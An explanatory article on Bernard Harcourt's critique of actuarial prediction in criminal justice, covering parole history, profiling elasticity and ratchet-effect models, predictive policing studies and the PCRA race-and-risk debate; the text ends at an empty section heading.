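# Bernard Harcourt's influence on critiques of algorithmic prediction and predictive policing

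## What Harcourt argued and where the arguments appear

Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar and critical theorist at Columbia University, argues that police, courts and parole boards should stop using statistical forecasts of who will offend. He made the case in *Against Prediction* (2006, usually cited as 2007), where he objected to the method itself and wanted a presumption against it throughout criminal law. Most people at the time objected to racial profiling on the highways but approved of other statistical ways of deciding whom to search or how long to hold people, because they thought such methods achieved more crime control for the money.

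Harcourt began his career in Montgomery, representing people on Alabama's death row with Bryan Stevenson at what is now the Equal Justice Initiative. He still represents prisoners sentenced to death or life without parole. He then taught law and political science at the University of Chicago, where he wrote *Against Prediction*, and moved to Columbia in 2014. He has also spent years editing the lectures of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how prisons and the sciences of human behaviour developed together. That interest shows in his work on prediction, where he repeatedly asks why a society should want so badly to know "the criminal" in advance.

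### What counts as actuarial

Harcourt criticizes a narrower set of practices than the book's title suggests. *Against Judgment* (Barnes, 2008), a review of the book by a law professor and statistician, quotes his definition of an actuarial method as one that decides how to treat a person from "statistical correlations between group traits and group criminal-offending rates". A search is actuarial if an officer searches a car because drivers of a certain age on a certain road have carried drugs more often than others. An officer who searches a car after seeing a bag of white powder on the seat also relies on a probability, but it concerns that particular car, so the search is not actuarial. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the powder too is suspicious only because of past cases, but it identifies the practices Harcourt has in mind.

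The usual alternative to actuarial prediction is clinical judgment. In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, Harcourt (2003) took the contrast from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A clinical prediction rests mainly on the subjective judgment of an experienced decision-maker. An actuarial prediction combines information mechanically and gives a frequency observed in past cases. Suppose 200 earlier parolees had the same score as the man now before the parole board, and 60 of them broke the terms of their release. The actuarial forecast is a 30 per cent chance that he will too, whoever reads the file. A clinical forecast is the conclusion an experienced board member reaches after talking to him.

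Harcourt would have police choose at random whom to search, and would drop forecasts of dangerousness after conviction. He does not want to return to clinical judgment.

### From the parole board to the highway

Parole created the demand for prediction. Reformers in the early twentieth century wanted punishment to fit the individual offender, and states adopted indeterminate sentences in response. The legislature set a maximum sentence, a prisoner became eligible for release after serving about a third of it, and a parole board chose the release date. By 1970 every state and the federal government had such a system. The boards had little information to base their decisions on, and Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, describes their early decisions as haphazard and based mainly on a brief interview with each prisoner.

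In the 1920s, Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, offered parole boards a formula. He and his colleagues searched the records of past parolees for facts associated with parole violation and combined them into a score. Some of their models added up dozens of equally weighted factors, while others gave different weights to a shorter list. Critics preferred regression analysis, which estimates what each factor contributes when the others stay fixed. Most of the models included race, along with criminal record, schooling and work. Some also sorted prisoners into types. Barnes lists "Farm boy", "Ne'er-do-well" and "Mean citizen", and Gross finds "hobo" and "gangster" in a 1931 model by Clark Tibbitts. A board using a table of these types looked up the prisoner's type to see how often men of that type had failed on parole. Illinois used Burgess's instrument for decades,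 according to Stevenson and Cox's *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026).

Harcourt argues that the reformers who wanted individual treatment wanted statistics from the start, and that clinical judgment prevailed in the early decades only because criminal justice agencies lacked the money for anything better. He therefore rejects the view that a humane, individual approach gave way to a cold statistical one. Critics of risk scores often complain that a score treats a person as a member of a group, and ask for individual attention instead. But if Harcourt is right, the scores themselves came from the wish to know the individual offender.

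Other states were slow to follow Illinois. California and the federal government adopted actuarial parole instruments in the 1970s, and by Gross's count twenty-six more states had done so by 2004. As the instruments spread, they used fewer factors. Family, neighbourhood and social background dropped out, leaving mostly the offence and the prior record. The California instrument of the 1970s used four factors, one of which was race. The main exception is the Level of Services Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which went back to using many factors. Harcourt attributes this partly to its use for purposes other than parole. When Gross wrote, the LSI-R was the most popular instrument, used in eight American states and in jurisdictions in Canada and Britain.

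Prediction also spread beyond parole. Lawmakers wrote criminal history into sentencing guidelines as a stand-in for future offending, and some argued for "selective incapacitation", which means using prison space for the people expected to commit the most crimes. Police drew up profiles of hijackers in the 1960s and of drug couriers in the 1980s. Harcourt treats all of these as one development. This is the book's boldest historical claim, because it means the same objection applies to a parole table from the 1920s and a highway search in the 1990s.

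Gross admires the history but thinks Harcourt gives race too small a role in it. Burgess also worked with Robert Park, a leading theorist of "race relations", and Gross doubts that race appeared in the parole tables by coincidence. Race also influenced parole decisions made without a formula. One study that Gross cites found that nearly twice as many black as white prisoners won parole in Alabama in 1940, when white employers were writing to parole boards to ask for farm hands.

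### The tools in the present debate

The modern descendant of Burgess's table is the risk assessment instrument, a scored list of factors that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. In an example from Stevenson and Cox, a label such as "high risk" might mean a 45 per cent chance of arrest for a new crime within a year. Judges consult these scores when they decide on bail, sentences and probation conditions, and parole boards consult them when they decide on release. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe the practice as prevalent across the United States and point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. An instrument meant to measure the risk of offending therefore measures the risk of arrest, and much of the later dispute is about how much the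 two differ.

Evidence-based sentencing means using such instruments to help decide who goes to prison and for how long. Its advocates say that judges already make predictions and that the instruments help them do it better. They think a tested formula should be compared with the untested hunch a judge would otherwise use. Erin Collins describes this argument, without endorsing it, in *Punishing Risk* (2018). In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2013) replies that many instruments include demographic and socioeconomic variables, and that basing a sentence on those violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

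In predictive policing, police use data to estimate where crime will occur, or who will be involved, and send officers accordingly. The company PredPol, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) takes as its example, patented an algorithm that forecasts crime "hotspots". Harcourt was not writing about such products. A decade after his book came out, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) still described them as "increasingly used". Harcourt analysed highway stops in most detail, and there an officer picks out a driver by a visible trait, while software that ranks city blocks picks out places. His argument may well apply to that software too, but a scholar who cites the book against PredPol is extending it, and has to show that a neighbourhood can take the place of a group of drivers in Harcourt's model.

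### Three critiques and a dozen years of texts

Harcourt makes three charges against actuarial methods:

- They may fail to reduce crime, and may even increase it, if the people whom police watch less respond more strongly to the change than the people whom police watch more.
- They produce a ratchet effect: the group that police target makes up a growing share of those caught, out of line with its share of offenders, and the new figures then seem to justify more targeting.
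- They distort ideas of just punishment. Harcourt writes that society has come to "displace earlier conceptions of just punishment with an actuarial optic", so that a sentence depends mainly on what a criminal record suggests about the future.

Readers disagree about which of these arguments is the strongest. Barnes picks the distortion of justice. The economics blogger econjeff (2020) found the first argument, about crime rates, the most compelling and thought the other two a bit underdeveloped. The statistician Cosma Shalizi also liked the first argument, and in *Harcourt contra divinationem* he calls the mathematical model behind it basic but compelling. The split is not very surprising, since readers can check the economics of the first argument line by line but can't test the third, a claim about a whole legal culture, in the same way.

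Harcourt developed the book's arguments in earlier articles. In the 2003 article, he gave a short version of the history and asked whether actuarial methods had helped make American prisons more racially unbalanced. His 2004 article on racial profiling included an early version of the economic objection. For a conference in November 2006, he wrote *Embracing Chance*, subtitled "A Polemic and Manifesto for the 21st Century". In it, Harcourt (2006) argues that every modern theory of punishment relies at some point on a leap of faith because the evidence runs out, and that society would do better to leave such matters to chance.

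Harcourt defended *Against Prediction* in a long reply to reviews by Gross, Yoram Margalioth and Yoav Sapir. The reply circulated in 2007 as a working paper, *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction*, and *Law & Social Inquiry* published it with the reviews in 2008. Harcourt next opposed reformers who hoped to reduce the prison population by using risk scores to identify inmates who were safe to release. *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010) warned that this would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. The *Federal Sentencing Reporter* published a revised version in 2015, with the added subtitle "The Dangers of Risk Assessment". Harcourt's book *Exposed*, on surveillance and self-display in the digital age, came out the same year.

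Harcourt's emphasis shifted from profiling itself to race. In the book Harcourt insisted, in a line that Gross quotes, that "the problem with racial profiling is about the profiling, not about race", and the book's objection would also apply to a profile of tax evaders. By 2010 Harcourt's main objection was about race, so someone who knows only the later essays could reasonably take Harcourt for mainly a critic of racial disparity.

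### How later authors cite Harcourt

The essays have had many readers. The 2010 version has 3,712 downloads and 24,327 abstract views on SSRN, an online repository of working papers. Those figures show little about how scholars used the argument, and scholars cite Harcourt for quite different purposes.

Some works cite Harcourt for his history. *Compounding Injustice* (2020), an article on prediction in decisions about imprisonment, cites him for the fact that California's "Base/Expectancy Score" of the 1970s counted race among its four factors. Stevenson and Cox rely more heavily on his book. They call it "seminal" and describe its first part as the closest thing to a forerunner of their own research, but they object that it traces risk assessment only to the movement for individual punishment. They trace it further back to eugenic criminology, the doctrine that crime comes mostly from people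 born defective, and find that doctrine's concepts and language in Burgess's own instrument. In their account, parole prediction was a way to sort "normals", whom a board could safely release, from "sub-normals", whom it should keep locked up. This is consistent with Harcourt's sequence of events but makes the desire to know the criminal look much less innocent. Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins settle whether courts should use the instruments now.

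Others cite Harcourt as an authority on race and inequality. In October 2010, within weeks of the first essay on race, the Marquette University Law School faculty blog post *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* repeated the concern that early release by risk score would mostly benefit white inmates. In a footnote, Stevenson and Cox summarise the whole book as an argument that prediction tools entrench inequality and may not improve public safety. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) uses Harcourt's vocabulary, reporting that "scholars have argued" that risk assessments produce a "ratchet effect" on the populations they profile.

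Harcourt's claim about crime rates depends on how different groups respond to policing, and in his 2010 essay he predicts what risk scores would do if prisons relied on them for release. Neither is a measurement, so an author who wants to show that a particular instrument has widened a racial gap needs data on that instrument, not just a citation of Harcourt.

Reviewers in 2008 responded to the book's argument in different ways. In *Against Prevention?*, Sapir accepts the critique of actuarial sentencing and wants to push it further. Barnes grants that Harcourt has found serious flaws in current practice but holds that none of them is fatal, because people who understand the limits of their data can correct for them. Margalioth concedes the least, maintaining in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* that profiling is always efficient and that actuarial methods have no theoretical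 flaw if used properly.

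## Whether profiling reduces crime, and how it skews police data

The case for profiling that Harcourt set out to refute came from economists. In 2001 John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd published *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, which Barnes calls the leading model of profiling. In the model, drivers weigh the gain from carrying drugs against the chance of being searched, and police try to maximize their hit rate, the share of searches that find an offence. If searches of black drivers succeed more often, police search more black drivers, who respond by carrying drugs less often, until searches of either group are equally likely to succeed. The model also gives a test for bigotry. Equal hit rates mean that police are merely being efficient, while a lower hit rate for black drivers means that officers are giving up successful searches to search black drivers.

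Harcourt objects that the purpose of policing is to reduce crime, and a policy that finds more drugs may also put more drugs on the road. Police can make only so many searches, so searching one group more means searching everyone else less, and everyone else may notice and offend more. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, gives the example of the American tax authorities, who singled out drywall contractors and car dealers for audits in the mid-1990s. Contractors and dealers would presumably cheat less, but accountants and bankers might cheat a bit more. Total offending depends on each group's elasticity of offending, the percentage change in its offending for a one per cent change in its chance of being searched.

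### A road with 100,000 drivers

In a hypothetical example, a road has 80,000 majority drivers, 6 per cent of whom carry drugs, and 20,000 minority drivers, 8 per cent of whom do. Police search 10 per cent of each group, then move 4,000 searches from the majority to the minority. For each percentage point that the majority's search rate falls, its offending rate rises by 0.2 points. For each point that the minority's search rate rises, its offending rate falls by only 0.05 points. The middle column below shows the result. The last column shows what happens if the majority hardly reacts, and its offending rate rises by 0.02 points instead of 0.2.

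| | Equal search rates | Profiling, responsive majority | Profiling, unresponsive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority search rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Minority search rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Majority offending | 6% | 7% | 6.1% |
| Minority offending | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Successful searches | 640 | 700 | 664 |
| Drivers carrying drugs | 6,400 | 7,000 | 6,280 |

In the middle column, the police do what the economists' model recommends. Hit rates are equal at 7 per cent, so the police pass the test for bigotry, and they make 60 more successful searches than before. But 600 more drivers carry drugs. In the last column, profiling reduces the number of drivers carrying drugs by 120.

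Each search that police shift from the majority to the minority adds 0.2 of an offender among the majority and removes 0.05 of one among the minority, so shifting 4,000 searches adds 600 offenders overall. Shalizi suggests that the majority's larger size contributes to this increase, but group size has no effect in this model, because a given number of searches changes each person's risk of being searched proportionally less in a bigger group.

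Harcourt's usual claim, that profiling raises crime if the profiled group is less elastic than the rest, is slightly too strong. If both groups had the same elasticity, moving searches to the minority would reduce crime, because the minority's higher offending rate leaves more offending to deter. If 6 per cent of the majority and 8 per cent of the minority offend, profiling raises crime only when the minority's elasticity is below three-quarters of the majority's.

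### What anyone knows about the elasticities

Harcourt acknowledges that nobody has measured these elasticities. He infers that the profiled group is less responsive by asking why a group that offends more because of poverty, upbringing or belief would respond to police in the same way as everyone else. In *Minority Report*, a blog post about risk prediction, Harcourt (2011) calls lower elasticity "a reasonable and conservative guess". It may be reasonable, but it isn't obviously conservative. A group could also offend more because more of its members are close to the line between offending and not, and patrols deter those people most easily.

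The evidence Harcourt found on people adapting to security measures comes from studies of terrorism. After airports in the United States installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by proportionally more. These studies show attackers switching methods, but the argument about profiling depends on one group taking over from another, and Harcourt found no empirical research on that.

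Peter Moskos, who teaches at John Jay College of Criminal Justice and reviewed the book for the *American Journal of Sociology*, finds the argument more intriguing "as theory than as practice". Moskos doubts that many street-level criminals think far enough ahead to weigh differences in sentence length. He also points out that the drug trade is racially segregated, so most suppliers can't hire from a racially diverse pool of couriers. If police stop more black couriers, the supplier sends more black couriers. This is a good objection to the middle column of the table, because if white drivers don't start carrying drugs when police turn away from them, the majority's response is nearer 0.02 than 0.2. But it also weakens the economists' case. Moskos allows that the risk of arrest may deter an individual courier, but a supplier can keep transporting drugs by sending more couriers.

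The elasticity argument shows that a rising hit rate is no evidence of falling crime, but it doesn't establish that highway profiling has increased crime. Shalizi draws the natural conclusion that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. Advocates who claim that it reduces crime first have to measure how people respond to it.

The middle column seems to contradict Margalioth's claim that profiling is always efficient, but the claim is conditional on police using the method properly. Police who knew the responses in that column and wanted to minimize crime would shift searches from the minority to the majority. If they stopped searching the minority and gave its 2,000 searches to the majority, minority offending would rise to 8.5 per cent, majority offending would fall to 5.5 per cent, and the number of offenders would drop from 6,400 to 6,100. That would still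 be profiling, with the majority as its target. Margalioth had co-written an article with Tomer Blumkin called *Targeting the Majority* (2006). On crime control alone, searching everyone at the same rate is the best policy only if an extra search deters equally in both groups. Harcourt's economic argument works against profiling by hit rate but not against profiling by elasticity, where he has to rely on the practical objection that nobody knows how strongly each group responds to searches.

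Barnes thinks it is possible to measure how different populations respond to policing. In Barnes's reading, the police in the economists' model fail to minimize crime because they aim for high hit rates instead, which are easy to count. As a remedy, Barnes proposes measuring those responses through a limited experiment with random stops. Citing Harcourt's reply to his critics, Barnes says Harcourt seems to treat the obstacles to such measurement as insurmountable. Barnes also notes that Harcourt's own model leaves out variation within groups. People in a group will not all respond alike, so even a good estimate of the group's elasticity would hide a lot of variation.

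### How the ratchet turns

To measure the ratchet effect, Harcourt compares the people who offend with the people who have contact with the criminal justice system, from arrest through to parole. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* reproduces the book's example, in which a minority makes up a fifth of a city and offends at a rate of 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. When police make 10,000 searches at random, they catch 640 people, a quarter of them from the minority. When they search the minority disproportionately, they catch 680, but the minority's share of arrests rises to 47 per cent, so the arrest data greatly overstate its share of offenders.

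A single round of profiling has that effect. The ratchet effect occurs when police use the distorted figures to plan the next round. In the example of the 100,000 drivers, suppose now that policing deters nobody and that police divide their 10,000 searches according to each group's share of the previous round's arrests.

| Round | Minority's share of searches | Minority's share of arrests | Minority's share of offenders |
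|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 37% | 44% | 25% |

In the first round, police search drivers at random, so the arrests accurately reflect each group's share of offenders. The minority makes up a fifth of drivers but a quarter of arrests. The distortion begins when police respond by making a quarter of their next searches in that group. Each round multiplies the ratio of minority to majority searches by 8/6. By the sixth round, more than half of all searches fall on the minority, and the share keeps climbing towards 100 per cent, even if no officer is prejudiced and nobody's behaviour changes.

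The mistake is easy to correct in theory. In round 4, police make about 3,721 searches of minority drivers and 298 arrests, and about 6,279 searches of majority drivers and 377 arrests. Dividing arrests by searches gives the true offending rates, 8 per cent and 6 per cent. Applying these rates to the 20,000 minority drivers and 80,000 majority drivers gives 1,600 and 4,800 offenders, so the minority's share of offenders is still 25 per cent.

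The correction depends on police recording the searches that found nothing and searching at random within each group. Harcourt stresses that hit rates are generally well above offending rates because officers pick out likely offenders. If officers are more selective with one group than with the other, the correction gives the wrong comparison. He therefore defines a "natural offending rate", the rate that would exist if police searched without regard to race, and argues that only random sampling can measure it.

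Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, apply a similar method to risk assessment instruments. They estimate the number of crimes in each group by dividing its arrests by the share of its crimes that lead to arrest, which they take from national surveys of victims and drug users. Among people with similar arrest records, four instruments gave black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people. When the researchers matched people on estimated crimes instead, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The estimates are only reliable if the national surveys describe one Texas county reasonably well, but they suggest that arrests differ from crimes enough to affect the measured disparity.

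*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (Margalioth, 2008) argues that Harcourt's ratchet relies on two implausible assumptions: that policing deters nobody, and that police make an obvious logical error. Harcourt's police gradually increase their targeting of the higher-offending group, when by their own reasoning they should target only that group from the start. The objection about logic is correct. With no deterrence, 10,000 searches of minority drivers would produce 800 arrests, more than searching any mix of the two groups. But profiling would still distort police data. Police who searched only minority drivers would immediately reach the point that the ratchet reaches gradually, where everyone arrested comes from a group that commits a quarter of the offences.

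Barnes objects more mildly that the ratchet depends on "slavish reliance on biased data", and that police could acknowledge the bias and limit their use of the data, or better, collect an unbiased sample. That would stop police from deceiving themselves, but it wouldn't by itself change who is in prison, because police who know the true rates and still want the most arrests would keep searching the minority more. Harcourt is concerned with the mismatch between who offends and who is imprisoned, so correcting the data answers only part of his objection.

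### Whether both arguments can hold

The two arguments are awkward to use together. Profiling can increase crime through elasticity only if people respond to policing, while the ratchet effect, as Harcourt presents it, assumes that they don't. Barnes reports that Harcourt conceded in his 2007–08 reply that the ratchet effect is not consistent with rational behaviour.

Harcourt's later writing presents the arguments as alternatives. In *Henry Louis Gates, Jr., Racial Profiling, and the Review Committee*, Harcourt (2009) says that the ratchet follows "even if we assume complete inelasticity". In the 2011 post, he argues that if people respond to punishment, profiling probably increases crime because the wrong people respond most. If they don't, profiling concentrates arrests on one group, which damages its members' jobs, schooling and families and so leads to more crime. This makes his position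 consistent, but the second argument now depends on a claim about the effects of arrest, for which he gives no figures in either post.

Harcourt concedes more than necessary, because the two effects can occur together when deterrence is partial. If the groups respond as in the middle column of the first table, and police again allocate searches by the last round's arrests, the minority's share of searches rises from 20 per cent to 25, 30 and then 35, a little more slowly than before. It settles at 60 per cent, where both groups offend at 7 per cent. The minority then makes up 60 per cent of arrests but 20 per cent of offenders, and there are 600 more offenders than at the start. Deterrence stops the ratchet only after this harm has occurred, and because the hit rates are equal, police see no reason to reverse the shift. This combination still requires the majority to respond much more strongly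 than the minority, and that difference remains unmeasured.

### From drivers to neighbourhoods

Predictive policing software raises a similar problem if its forecasts send officers to a place and the crimes they find there go back into the data. For *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group ran the algorithm published by PredPol's developers on 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Those records showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm's forecasts would have sent police disproportionately to black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In a second experiment, Lum and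 Isaac assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the software sent them. The new records increasingly reinforced the algorithm's earlier forecasts.

This was a simulation, and no officer in Oakland acted on the forecasts. PredPol answered, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair reply about the product, but in making it PredPol also concedes that drug crime data depend on where police look.

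A year later, Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model to prove why police go back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They linked the severity of the problem to the difference in crime rates between areas. In the ratchet example too, the gap between 8 and 6 per cent causes the growth, and the shares would not change if the rates were equal. Ensign and colleagues' remedy corrects the data going into the software rather than the software itself, much as dividing arrests by searches corrects the figures without changing how the police behave. In their model, crime reports from the public weaken the loop but can't remove it entirely unless the inputs are also corrected.

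Both studies describe a mechanism like Harcourt's, but that doesn't show that the researchers took it from him. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, a philosophical article, makes the connection explicitly. It quotes Harcourt's book, describing him as an economist, and calls the feedback loop in predictive policing "one instance" of his ratchet effect. To make the idea fit, the article treats the black residents of areas with many arrests as the profiled group. It then argues that the objection is inconclusive, because some systems rely on reports from victims. Someone whose car is stolen overnight usually doesn't know the thief's race, so prejudice can't affect the decision to report it. Reporting may even skew the figures the other way, and software trained on calls to the police could underestimate crime in black neighbourhoods. In a survey the article cites, 78 per cent of white Americans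 said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, against 54 per cent of African Americans.

Other writers cite Harcourt for a different claim. In *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, Susser (2021) credits the feedback loop to Ensign and colleagues and to Lum and Isaac, and cites Harcourt for the claim that statistical methods change what people think punishment is for. The ratchet effect has thus become a standard worry about predictive policing, often without credit to Harcourt.

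### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where researchers compared an algorithm's daily forecasts with those of the police department's own crime analysts. After each crime, the algorithm raises its estimate of the chance of more crime nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, reports that patrols following the algorithm had 7.4 per cent less crime (burglary, car theft and theft from cars) per thousand minutes of patrol than patrols following the analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same experiment and found no significant difference between the two kinds of patrol in the proportion of arrests from each racial or ethnic group.

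The Markup (2021) observed that the result means the software was no worse than human analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent too many officers to black and Latino areas, equal arrest shares would leave that skew in place. Harcourt's argument calls for a comparison with random patrols, which the trial did not include. The trial is weak evidence against him on crime, because it suggests that better targeting of places can reduce property crime. It also suggests that offenders respond to patrols, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet that assumes no deterrence. But it doesn't show which groups responded, so the comparative elasticities are still unknown, as they were in 2007.

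Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, but police forces from Argentina to Germany were still buying predictive tools at the start of 2026, according to Aaron Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?*. Spitler also described vendors selling systems that combine arrest records, vehicle registrations and social media posts to pick out individuals as well as places. He repeats the complaint that records of past over-policing lead officers back to the same communities, but does not cite Harcourt. In one respect, the newer products are closer than PredPol to the highway profiling Harcourt analysed. They can select people by their traits, so applying his argument to them does not require showing that a neighbourhood can stand in for a group.

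## Whether risk scores stand in for race

Courts and parole boards scored individuals long before police software did. In both versions of *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt opposed reformers who wanted to release prisoners with low risk scores.

### The argument of the two essays

Harcourt argues that risk "has collapsed into prior criminal history", because the instruments have dropped most other factors, and that criminal history "has become a proxy for race", because black Americans are more likely to have a record. He concludes that if prisons release people with low scores, a disproportionate number of those released will be white, and the racial imbalance among those still in prison will "unquestionably" get worse.

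Harcourt cites mental hospitals as a precedent. In the 1970s, states began to commit people according to how dangerous they seemed, and the proportion of non-white patients among those admitted rose from 18.3 per cent in 1968 to 31.7 per cent in 1978, according to figures from the 2010 essay quoted in a Marquette University Law School post. The rise is only suggestive, because much else about mental hospitals changed in that decade. Harcourt also recalls the open use of race in parole prediction, the part of the history that Gross thought the book had underplayed. The Marquette post calls it much less pernicious to rely on criminal history than on race itself.

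In the 2015 version, Harcourt also warns about what happens to people after they receive a high score. He expects a ratchet effect on everyone in the higher-risk categories, whatever their race, with the same damage to jobs, schooling and families that he expects from profiling. He concedes that risk tools help politicians justify releases, because they can blame the instrument if something goes wrong, and that this has some value in a country where toughness on crime wins votes, but he thinks the harm to racial justice is greater.

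Harcourt proposes sending fewer people to prison instead. The 2010 essay cites evidence that new admissions did more than longer sentences to fill American prisons, so using prediction to shorten terms would not address the main cause. This is sensible, but admitting fewer people doesn't by itself remove the racial problem. A court must still decide whom to spare, and if it spares people with short records, it selects as the risk instruments do.

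### Which factors the critics reject

The 2015 essay appeared in an issue of the *Federal Sentencing Reporter* that Sonja Starr edited. At the time, at least twenty states used risk instruments in some or all sentencing decisions. *The Risk Assessment Era*, Starr's introduction to the issue, presents the advocates of these instruments first. Richard Kopf, a federal judge, argued for using them in sentencing and defended the use of demographic facts to predict risk. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and three co-authors reported that instruments for bail decisions can work well without demographic or socioeconomic factors. Richard Berk and Jordan Hyatt argued that machine learning, in which a computer finds predictive patterns in past cases, can make forecasts more accurate.

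Harcourt's objection concerns the records that any risk-scoring method learns from, so greater accuracy would not answer it. If police arrested black people more often in the past, a more accurate forecast of arrest will reproduce that pattern more closely.

Starr objects to demographic and socioeconomic factors but accepts criminal history as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, took a similar view in a speech that the issue reprints. Harcourt differs from both in rejecting criminal history as a factor.

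Starr's and Harcourt's objections conflict. An instrument that satisfied Starr would leave out jobs, schooling and marriage, and would have to rely more heavily on the criminal record. Milgram's group presented the absence of socioeconomic factors as a strength, and for Starr it is one, but on Harcourt's argument it could make the racial imbalance worse. A legislature can't meet both objections by changing the factors unless it finds predictors unrelated to either poverty or the criminal record.

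### A test on federal offenders

The most direct test of Harcourt's claim came a year later, in Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp's *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016). They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers fill in when someone begins supervision. Skeem is a professor at Berkeley, and Lowenkamp works for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the PCRA.

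The PCRA has fifteen items and a maximum of 18 points. Nine of those points come from the criminal history section, which counts prior arrests, violent offences and earlier violations of supervision, and adds points for being young. The rest cover work and education, family and social ties, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change. Officers use the score to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. The score is not used in federal sentencing, and Lowenkamp advises against using it for sentencing or release without further research.

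The researchers began with 150,614 people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013, and 48,475 of them met the study's criteria. They paired each black offender with a white offender of the same sex and age who had committed the same type of offence. This left 33,074 people, half of them black, according to the June 2016 draft, though the abstracts of both the draft and the published article give 34,794. The researchers followed everyone for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average.

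They first asked whether a given score means the same thing for both races. The table shows the percentage of people in each risk category whom police later arrested.

| PCRA category | Any arrest, black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
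| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The instrument does not generally overestimate black offenders' chance of arrest, and it slightly overestimates white offenders' chance of violent arrest. By the usual standard in psychological testing, it is close to unbiased.

Black offenders had an average risk score of 7.37 points and white offenders 6.23, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The two groups' scores overlapped by 86.5 per cent. Criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of the gap in averages, and work and education for another 28 per cent.

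Pairing offenders by age, sex and offence isolates the effect of race, but it also hides part of the difference that courts would see, since they sentence people without pairing them. Among all 48,475 people, the average scores were 7.65 and 5.79. The gap rose to more than half a standard deviation (d = 0.56), and criminal history accounted for 73 per cent of it. These figures are more relevant to Harcourt's prediction about prisons than those from the paired sample.

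The study also supports Harcourt's first premise more than Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge. If we pick at random one offender whom police later arrested for violence and one whom they did not, the full PCRA gives the first a higher score 72 per cent of the time when both are black and 75 per cent when both are white. The criminal history section alone does so 71 and 75 per cent of the time. Skeem and Lowenkamp report that the other sections improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount, but warn that almost any difference is significant in a sample this large. For violent arrest, at least, risk on the PCRA has very nearly collapsed into criminal history, if we count youth as part of criminal history.

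### Two meanings of "proxy"

Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that criminal history "is not a proxy for race". They take their definition of a proxy from Kraemer and colleagues, who published a scheme in 2001 for classifying how risk factors work together. On this definition, a proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with another factor that predicts the outcome. Grey hair, for example, predicts death only because it is correlated with age, so once we know someone's age, hair colour adds nothing to the prediction.

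Criminal history would therefore be a proxy for race only if race were the real predictor of violent arrest, but criminal history had the stronger correlation with it, 0.21 against 0.05 for race. The researchers classify criminal history as a mediator, meaning that race is associated with criminal history, which is in turn associated with later arrest. They estimate that 76 per cent of the total effect of race on violent arrest ran through criminal history. They add that associations of this kind can't prove causation.

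Harcourt was making a weaker claim. Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Georgia, points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* that he calls criminal history a proxy because it correlates with race, so selecting people by their records burdens one race more, whether or not the records also predict crime in their own right. She concludes that the two sides "just define 'proxy' differently".

That seems right, so the study refutes a claim that Harcourt's argument does not depend on. The test was also very unlikely to come out in his favour. Skeem and Lowenkamp expected criminal history not to meet their definition, because earlier research had found that it predicts reoffending much better than race does. The mediation result fits Harcourt's argument fairly well, because if most of the link between race and violent arrest runs through the criminal record, then the scores of an instrument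 built on that record will reflect most of that link.

The word "proxy" in Harcourt's title suggests that a judge who sentences by criminal record is really sentencing by race, which is a stronger claim than his argument requires. The data are evidence against this claim. In the paired sample, the correlation between race and criminal history was only 0.17, so a person's record is a poor guide to their race. Records also predict arrest about equally well within each race.

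Other legal scholars use the word "proxy" roughly as Harcourt does. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, lists prior arrest among the variables that people call proxies because they correlate strongly with race, but calls the right definition "far from obvious". In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie describe the "proxy effects" of race that arise when an algorithm uses factors correlated with race, and give criminal history as an example.

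### Who would be left in prison

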